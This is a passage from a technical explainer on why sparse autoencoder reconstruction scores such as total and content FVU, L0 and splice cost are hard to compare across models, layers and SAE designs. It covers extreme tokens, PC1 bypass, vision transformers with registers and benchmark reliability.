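| Delisle and Tan, BOS included | 16,384 | 64 | 0.008 | 0.255 |
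| Llama Scope, special tokens excluded | 32,768 | 32 | 0.371 | 0.378 |

One SAE explains 99.2% of the variance and the other explains 62.9%. Their total FVU differs by a factor of 45, but their content FVU differs by only a factor of 1.5, which is plausible for SAEs whose L0 differs by a factor of two.

The figure for Pythia isn't quite comparable with the others. It comes from one SAE for Pythia-160M, scored on 2,049-token contexts, while the other collections were scored on 128-token contexts. At 128 tokens, the same SAE's ratio is 8.1.

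Medians also hide variation within a collection. In Gemma Scope, the ratio is 1.04 at layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B and 1.56 at layer 21. All four dictionaries tested at layer 21 have the same ratio, even though their L0 ranges from 35 to 127 and the largest has eight times as many directions as the smallest. The ratio therefore depends much more on the layer than on the dictionary, so a collection's median depends on which layers researchers test. Delisle and Tan tested three layers of each Gemma 2 model. If they had tested only the middle ones, Gemma Scope's median would have been 1.40 instead of 1.05.

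Excluding the same kinds of token from two models doesn't make total FVU comparable either. The next table compares dictionaries with about 16,000 directions for layers near the middle of two Gemma models, with special tokens excluded from both.

| Model and layer | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 42 | 0.245 | 0.305 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 82 | 0.206 | 0.257 |
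| Gemma-3-1B, layer 13 | 61 | 0.124 | 0.274 |

Interpolating between the two Gemma-2-2B dictionaries gives a total FVU of about 0.22 and a content FVU of about 0.28 at an L0 of 61. The Gemma-3-1B dictionary's total FVU is only slightly more than half the interpolated value, but outside PC1 its FVU is almost the same as the interpolated one.

McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 for five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and used several of the same dictionary sizes and L0 targets for all of them. Dictionaries with matching settings are therefore easy to find, but their sizes relative to the models differ. A dictionary with 16,384 directions has about 26 times as many directions as the smallest model's residual stream has coordinates, but only about three times as many as the largest model's. If scores worsened with model size, the dictionary's shrinking relative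 size could explain it.

Cagnetta and Acevedo applied a norm cutoff to all five of their models, which deals with extreme tokens more directly. However, their score is uncentered, so it still depends on how far each model's mean activation lies from zero. Suppose SAEs for two models both have a centered FVU of 0.20, but the mean accounts for 20% of the activations' average squared length in one model and 60% in the other. Their uncentered scores would be 84% and 92%.

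### Vision transformers with and without registers

Isolating the effect of extreme tokens requires similar models with and without them. DINOv2, the vision transformer with extreme background patches, comes close to providing such a pair because a later version was trained with registers and has almost no outliers. Delisle and Tan trained the same kind of SAE on both versions. In the original network, they also tried redirecting only two neurons, instead of 50, to an added register.

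| Network | Largest norm relative to median | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Original, two neurons redirected | 19 | 75.7% | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| Trained with registers | 1.7 | 4.0% | 0.428 | 0.441 |

The SAE for the network with registers has about 33 times the total FVU of the SAE for the original network, but only 1.3 times the content FVU. Redirecting two neurons raised total FVU more than sixfold but content FVU by only 2%, which is strong evidence that the outliers produce most of the difference in total FVU.

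Content FVU still rises from 0.34 to 0.44. Separate training is probably not the main reason, because redirecting 50 neurons in the original network raised it almost as much, to 0.43. The outlier patches may also contribute some variance outside PC1 that is easy to reconstruct, but the experiment didn't test this. Overfitting may have raised the absolute FVU scores on the test images, because the SAEs were trained on only 512 images, or about 131,000 patches, and training used each patch roughly 300 times.

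Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) address the problem in *Beyond Semantics*, a study of the image-text model CLIP, by reporting scores for outliers separately. They trained SAEs with an L0 of about 30 on twelve vision transformers from four families. They counted a patch as an outlier if its norm exceeded a threshold they chose for each model, such as 60 for CLIP-B/16. The table shows five of the twelve models.

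| Model | FVU, all patches | FVU, outliers | Cosine similarity, all patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.099 | 0.021 | 0.923 |
| DINOv2 Base | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0.911 |
| DINOv2 Large | 0.115 | 0.001 | 0.917 |
| DINOv2 Giant | 0.062 | 0.002 | 0.912 |
| DeiT3 Base | 0.215 | 0.101 | 0.900 |

In all twelve models, outliers had a lower FVU than patches overall, even though the SAEs used fewer directions to reconstruct them. In DINOv2 Base, the SAE used an average of about 7 directions for outliers, compared with 29 for all patches.

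The three DINOv2 models have almost the same average cosine similarity, but FVU is three times as high for Large as for Base. Cosine similarity gives every patch equal weight, so the SAEs probably reconstruct ordinary patches about equally well in all three models. FVU probably differs because outliers account for more of the variance in Base than in Large.

The most useful number for comparing these models would be the FVU on ordinary patches, which Ro and colleagues don't report. It can't be calculated from the other two without knowing how much of the variance outliers hold. If $q$ is that share and both scores use the same mean, then

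$$\text{FVU}_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{all}} - q\,\text{FVU}_{\text{outlier}}}{1-q}.$$

For DINOv2 Base, this gives 0.08 if outliers hold half of the variance and 0.38 if they hold 90%.

### Scores relative to a dedicated SAE

Researchers can compare each score with what an ordinary SAE achieves on the same model, instead of trying to make the models' variances alike. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one dictionary for four small language models this way. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share a list of 32,768 weights, each meant to have the same meaning in every model.

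Each model also has a dedicated SAE, trained with the same dictionary size, L0 (128) and text as the shared dictionary. The shared dictionary's variance explained is divided by the dedicated SAE's. The table shows the results when active directions are selected separately for each model, along with the ratio of the two errors, calculated from the same scores.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
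|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, dedicated SAE | 83.8% | 80.7% | 81.2% | 86.8% |
| Variance explained, shared dictionary | 80.4% | 79.4% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Ratio of variance explained | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Ratio of errors | 1.21 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.36 |

This comparison accounts for several differences between the models. The dedicated SAE reconstructs vectors of the same width with the same L0, so the baseline is higher for a model that is easy to reconstruct. Tokenizer differences also matter less, because Ognev and colleagues matched stretches of text across all four models and used only the activation at the end of each stretch. About 93% of these stretches were a single token in every model.

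The models' median activation norms differ by up to three orders of magnitude, so without normalization the same relative error could give MSEs that differ by a factor of a million. Scale also affected training, because for part of it the method chose active directions by adding up the weights from all four encoders. In an early version that added them without normalization, Gemma's encoder accounted for 93% of the total. Gemma kept 96% of its dedicated SAE's score, while the other three models kept only 90 to 92%.

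But dividing one variance explained by another doesn't remove the variance from the result. If $V$ is the model's total variance and $E_s$ and $E_d$ are the errors of the shared dictionary and the dedicated SAE, then

$$\frac{1-\text{FVU}_s}{1-\text{FVU}_d} = \frac{V-E_s}{V-E_d}, \qquad \frac{\text{FVU}_s}{\text{FVU}_d} = \frac{E_s}{E_d}.$$

Only the ratio of errors is independent of $V$. If the variance is 1 and the errors are 0.30 for the shared dictionary and 0.25 for the other SAE, the ratio of variance explained is 0.93. Adding a PC1 with a variance of 99 that both SAEs reconstruct perfectly raises this ratio to 0.9995, although the shared dictionary still has 20% more error.

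The average ratio of 96.6% that Ognev and colleagues report is therefore equivalent to about 16% more squared error. Splicing the reconstructions into the models gives a similar result. The shared dictionary recovers 95.7% of the loss caused by replacing activations with their mean, compared with 96.3% for the dedicated SAEs, so it leaves about 16% more of that loss unrecovered.

Ognev and colleagues avoided the worst distortion by using layers about 85% of the way through each model, where no token was more than eight times the median size. But one direction can hold much of the variance even without very large tokens. At about the same depth in Gemma-3-1B, the ratio of content to total FVU implies that PC1 holds at least 26% of the variance on Wikipedia text. If that also holds for the text used here, the dedicated SAE's FVU of 0.13 would correspond to a content FVU of about 0.18, and Gemma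 might not be the easiest of the four models to reconstruct after all.

The ratio also depends on how well researchers trained the dedicated SAEs. Compared with weaker SAEs that explained 80.5% of the variance on average instead of 83.1%, the same shared dictionary has a ratio of 0.999. Ognev and colleagues later attached three more models to the finished dictionary by training only a new encoder and decoder for each. Qwen3.5-2B reached a ratio of 0.97. The other two slightly outperformed their dedicated SAEs, with ratios of 1.006 and 1.010, so a dedicated SAE's score is not an upper limit on what a dictionary of that size can achieve.

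## Can scores be compared between SAE designs?

Comparing SAEs on the same layer and the same text removes the differences between models and layers. Comparing them by total FVU can still be unfair, because SAE designs differ in how they handle the few tokens and the one direction that largely determine it.

An SAE can explain most of the variance while rarely activating. Delisle and Tan trained ten TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with an added L1 penalty that was far too strong. The median L0 was 0.05, or one active direction for every 20 tokens. These SAEs still explained 95.4% of the variance, although their FVU outside PC1 was 1.00, no better than always guessing the mean. If they were active only at first positions, which make up about 1.3% of tokens, they used about four directions at each.

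Small differences in error along PC1 can also outweigh large ones elsewhere. PC1 holds 99.89% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, so removing a 0.1% error along PC1 lowers total FVU as much as reducing content FVU by 0.89 does.

### How designs divide their directions among tokens

A TopK SAE allows $k$ directions for every token, however hard the token is to reconstruct. The other designs let the number vary, and an L1 penalty also changes the size of the weights.

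Suppose that one direction of length 1 is active and that the activation has a component $a$ along it. The SAE minimizes $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ over the weight $f$, and the best choice is

$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

The weight is too small by $\lambda/2$, whatever the size of $a$. If $\lambda$ is 4, the shortfall is 2, which is a fifth of a weight of 10 but less than a thousandth of a weight of 3,000. Shrinkage can therefore affect every ordinary token but barely change pooled FVU, as long as extreme tokens account for most of the variance.

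In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues designed the Gated SAE to avoid this problem. One part of its encoder decides which directions are active and another sets their weights, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first part. Enlarging the weights of an ordinary SAE after training is not enough, because the penalty can also distort the directions the SAE learns. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active directions for comparable fidelity. They also take up to 50% more computation to train, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50% larger dictionaries, which makes the comparison equal in computation but not in dictionary size.

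With JumpReLU, the L0 penalty is the same for every active direction. If one token's activation vector is 100 times as long as another's, the same relative improvement removes 10,000 times as much squared error, so many more directions can be worth their penalty on extreme tokens. BatchTopK creates a similar pressure because it keeps the largest weights in a batch, which tend to belong to extreme tokens.

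L0 is also an average over tokens, so it can hide large differences between them. An L0 of 64 could mean 50 active directions on each of 99 ordinary tokens and 1,450 on one extreme token. If the SAE applies a fixed threshold at test time, as BatchTopK usually does, its L0 would be 53.5 on text with one extreme token in 400.

However, SAEs don't always use more directions for extreme tokens. In the vision transformers that Ro and colleagues studied, SAEs used fewer directions for outlier patches than for patches overall, though only slightly fewer in DINOv2 Giant. Reporting L0 separately for extreme and ordinary tokens would show how a design distributes its active directions between them.

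### Comparing designs at the same L0

Default settings rarely give different designs the same L0. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compares eight SAE families on a model trained to play the board game Othello. L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808 at their default settings and from 184 to 260 after tuning. The tuned dictionaries' scores for how well they represented the state of the board still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

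Penalty coefficients are a poor substitute for a measured L0. A coefficient of 0.3 brought L0 close to zero in Delisle and Tan's ten GPT-2 SAEs but left it at 63.5 in another of their GPT-2 experiments. Changing the scale of the inputs also shifts L0 at a fixed penalty, so a design that normalizes its inputs may appear better or worse only because it uses a different number of directions.

*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, an online post, proposed an SAE whose weights stay between 0 and 1. The post found no visible difference in how well the new and old designs preserved GPT-2's predictions, but their average L0 differed by up to a factor of two. When a reader asked about this in the comments, the post's author added a comparison for a layer where L0 was nearly equal, and again found no visible difference. A later comment warned that a factor of two in L0 makes a large difference to reconstruction,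 and recommended comparing whole curves or two SAEs with almost the same L0.

Delisle and Tan's TopK results for GPT-2 give a rough estimate of how L0 affects content FVU, which fell by about 0.035 each time L0 doubled between 32 and 128. When they compared designs, they tuned ReLU SAEs towards an L0 of 64 but got values from 49 to 74, depending on the model. The GPT-2 SAEs had an L0 of 49, which alone should raise content FVU by about 0.013 compared with an L0 of 64.

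The same slope helps separate the effect of design from that of sparsity. Delisle and Tan tested two ways of setting JumpReLU's thresholds on GPT-2. Learned thresholds gave a content FVU of 0.163 at an L0 of 57, while periodically recalibrated ones gave 0.140 at an L0 of 65. The difference in L0 should account for about 0.007 of that gap, less than a third, so recalibration probably helps.

Current papers usually compare SAE designs by training each one at several sparsity levels. *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, compares explained variance and loss recovered at matched L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering L0 values from 20 to 200, because many of SAEBench's measures depend strongly on sparsity. In their tests, the designs differed clearly below an L0 of 100, with BatchTopK ahead of TopK and ReLU last, but most performed about equally well between 100 and 500. A comparison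 at a single L0 can therefore make a difference look more general than it is.

### Taking PC1 out of the SAE's job

Even at a matched L0, a TopK SAE can use most of its budget on PC1. On large-norm tokens, about 63 of its 64 active directions are PC1-aligned, which here means a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with PC1. PC1 bypass removes the need for them:

1. Compute the mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ of the training activations and the unit vector $\mathbf{v}_1$ along PC1.
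2. For each token, calculate its PC1 coefficient, $c = \mathbf{v}_1\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)$.
3. Train the SAE to reconstruct what remains, $\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu-c\,\mathbf{v}_1$.
4. Add $\boldsymbol\mu + c\,\mathbf{v}_1$ to the SAE's output before passing it to the language model.

The language model therefore still receives the large PC1 component that it needs for attention sinks. The table shows how often standard SAEs use PC1-aligned directions, and the average squared error outside PC1 for standard and bypass SAEs.

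| Model | Tokens | Share of tokens | PC1-aligned directions active | Error, standard | Error, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Large norm | 1.4% | 63 | 247 | 106 |
| GPT-2 | Ordinary | 98.6% | 2.9 | 576 | 565 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Large norm | 2.9% | 63 | 159 | 61 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary | 97.1% | 1.3 | 385 | 382 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large norm | 1.9% | 63 | 21,004 | 2,506 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary | 98.1% | 27 | 1,167 | 989 |

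Bypass cuts the error on large-norm tokens by 57% in GPT-2 and 88% in Qwen, but on ordinary tokens by only 2% and 15%. Qwen gains more on ordinary tokens because its standard SAE uses 27 directions on PC1 even for those tokens. The extreme tokens probably cause this by shifting the dataset mean. Comparing total with content FVU on Qwen's ordinary tokens implies that at least 95% of their squared distance from that mean lies along PC1, so a standard SAE has to reconstruct a large offset on every token.

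The next table shows how much bypass helped in all nine language models. Both types of SAE could use up to 64 active directions per token, and the bypass SAE also had the PC1 coefficient.

| Model | Reduction in content FVU | Splice cost, standard | Splice cost, bypass | Reduction in splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.2% | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.9% | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |
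| Pythia-160M | 1.4% | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.6% | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.9% | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.9% | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.2% | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8% | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |

Content FVU fell by less than 5% in eight of the nine models. In GPT-2, it fell by 0.003, about a quarter of the difference expected between an L0 of 49 and one of 64. Qwen was the exception, with a 33.9% reduction, but this overstates the change on ordinary text because about two thirds of it came from the 1.9% of tokens with large norms.

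### How should stored values count?

The bypass SAE in these comparisons uses 65 numbers per token, and the standard SAE uses 64. To match the totals, Delisle and Tan also trained bypass SAEs with 63 active directions. The table gives averages over three training runs. The loss is the model's next-token loss when reconstructions replace the original activations.

| Model | Score | Standard, 64 | Bypass, 63 + 1 | Bypass, 64 + 1 |
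|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Content FVU | 0.1365 | 0.1343 | 0.1332 |
| GPT-2 | Loss | 4.114 | 4.116 | 4.114 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Content FVU | 0.2214 | 0.2188 | 0.2181 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Loss | 3.196 | 3.184 | 3.185 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Content FVU | 0.1975 | 0.1952 | 0.1945 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Loss | 3.042 | 3.036 | 3.035 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Content FVU | 0.3233 | 0.2018 | 0.2011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Loss | 2.505 | 2.465 | 2.462 |

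With equal totals, Qwen keeps more than 99% of its improvement in content FVU. The other models keep between about two thirds and four fifths, so the extra number accounted for about a fifth to a third of their small gains. This roughly matches the predicted effect of L0. Going from 63 to 64 directions should lower GPT-2's content FVU by 0.0008, and the measured difference is 0.0010.

Storing an extra value doesn't necessarily lower content FVU. In the vision transformer DINOv2, storing the component along a random direction gave a content FVU of 0.344, compared with 0.343 for the standard SAE and 0.333 with PC1 bypass. In GPT-2, combining bypass with coordinate normalization stored three values alongside 63 active directions, but its content FVU was 0.147, worse than the standard SAE's.

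Adding stored values to L0 is a sensible minimum, but it counts the PC1 coefficient the same as an active direction, even though they carry different information. An active direction encodes both which direction was chosen and its weight. The PC1 coefficient encodes only a weight, because its direction is fixed, but it is an exact copy of part of the input. In Qwen, a bypass "SAE" with no active directions would explain 99.89% of the variance with this one number. Total FVU is therefore almost useless for judging what a bypass SAE has learned, and content FVU is the better score to compare.

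Stored values don't have to be calculated separately for each activation. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, add one learned vector for each entry in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t),$$

where $t$ is the current token. The lookup vector is the same whenever that token appears, so the SAE's active directions only have to represent how the context changes the activation. Dooms and Wilhelm proposed this because many SAE directions seem to do little more than identify common tokens. In Bloom's layer-8 dictionary for GPT-2 small, they estimate that 35 to 45% of directions mainly reconstruct common single tokens. Common tokens appear often in the training average, so reconstructing them well lowers the loss more than reconstructing rare ones.

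At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active directions. Counting the lookup vector as one more active direction hardly changes this, since 25% of an L0 of 40 is ten directions. The lookup table's parameters affect the comparison more. GPT-2 has 50,257 vocabulary entries, so the table contains about 38.6 million numbers, while the encoder and decoder of the 12,288-direction SAE have 18.9 million together. An ordinary SAE with three times as many directions would have about as many parameters as the Tokenized SAE and would reconstruct better than the smaller ordinary SAE. But it would take far longer to train, whereas the lookup table added only 3 to 5% to training time.

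The lookup table in a Tokenized SAE also changes which baseline should count as a score of zero. Suppose 60% of a layer's variance is between the average activations of different tokens and 40% is within tokens. A perfect lookup table would then explain 60% of the variance with an L0 of zero. If the full Tokenized SAE has an FVU of 0.20, it leaves half of the within-token variance unexplained. FVU is still a fair way to compare its full reconstruction with an ordinary SAE's, but measuring what the sparse directions add requires the lookup table alone as the baseline.

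Dooms and Wilhelm score reconstruction by dividing each token's squared error by the squared length of that token's activation vector, so their scores aren't directly comparable with pooled FVU.

### Does better reconstruction mean a better dictionary?

SAEBench's results suggest that the SAE design that best preserves the model's predictions often isn't the best on other measures. Karvonen and colleagues included Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, so that some directions stay general while others become specific. In the L0 range of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of eight measures, including how well single directions detect concepts and how cleanly the dictionary separates related facts, but they did worse than TopK and BatchTopK at preserving the model's predictions for a given L0.

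*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found serious problems with two of those five measures. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether deleting a few directions makes a classifier stop relying on a misleading cue. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether deleting directions for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts intact. When the tests deleted 500 directions, both scores got worse as SAEs trained. Even with the usual ten deletions, a perfect dictionary had a lower SCR score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features.

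Matryoshka leads on the three measures other than SCR and TPP, so SAEBench's broader conclusion still has support. Chanin found that the most reliable measure tested was a version of concept detection with 113 datasets instead of five, but even this had trouble separating similar SAEs. Among four Matryoshka variants with three training runs each, only seven of 34 measures showed differences between variants that clearly exceeded the noise, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures.

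In Chanin's tests, MSE separated SAEs more clearly and steadily than any other measure, which makes it useful for comparing small changes to a design. But the tests used only one layer of Gemma-2-2B, so the problems of comparing different variances didn't arise. A stable score can also measure the wrong thing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports synthetic tests in which BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one of the two data settings.

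Two dictionaries can also reconstruct equally well but differ in ways that matter to users. Delisle and Tan added L1 penalties of several strengths to TopK SAEs for GPT-2. With the strongest penalty, content FVU stayed at 0.139 and L0 stayed close to 64, but the share of the 50 most important directions that reappeared in another training run rose from 6% to 95%. The penalty is larger when PC1 is built from combinations of directions that need larger weights, so different runs tend to settle on similar directions.

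### Can splice cost settle the comparison?

Splice cost doesn't require choosing a variance to normalize by, and it weights errors along PC1 by how much they disrupt the model. By this measure, the evidence for bypass is strong in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the improvement remains at an equal budget. The evidence is weaker in GPT-2. Splice cost fell by 8.3% in one training run tested on 256 text sequences, but it did not improve on average across three runs tested on 64 sequences. Choosing between designs whose next-token loss differs by less than 0.01 requires several training runs and more text.

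Papers also use different units for the increase in loss that an SAE causes. For layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, Dooms and Wilhelm give 0.076 for an ordinary TopK SAE, as a fraction of the original loss, while Delisle and Tan give 0.108 as a plain difference. Converted to a fraction, Delisle and Tan's figure is 0.034, the lower of the two. The SAEs also had different training data and slightly different numbers of active directions, so even the converted figures don't isolate the effect of a design.

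Loss recovered, the version in SAEBench, reintroduces a divisor because it measures the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE relative to the increase from replacing activations with zeros. The increase from zeroing can be very large in a model that relies on massive activations. In Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing only the PC1 coefficient with its mean raises the loss by 5.9. If replacing everything with zeros raised it by about the same amount, standard and bypass SAEs would recover 98.0% and 98.9% of the loss, so the bypass SAE's 44% smaller increase in loss would appear as a difference of less than one percentage point.

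The loss also depends only on the probability of the token that came next. If a reconstruction halves that probability at one position and doubles it at another, the average loss doesn't change, although both predictions did. A commenter on the normalization post therefore distinguished this loss from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. Changes at different positions can't cancel in KL divergence, so it is a useful second check when splicing in two designs' reconstructions raises the loss by nearly the same amount.

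The loss increase from splicing in SAE reconstructions depends on which activations researchers replace. For example, the GPT-2 SAE trained without high-norm tokens might increase loss little more than the standard SAE if researchers kept the original activations at those tokens. Karvonen and colleagues mask BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens in all of SAEBench's evaluations. This excludes most massive activations in Gemma-2-2B but leaves many in Pythia-160M, where how well a design reconstructs them can still affect its rank.
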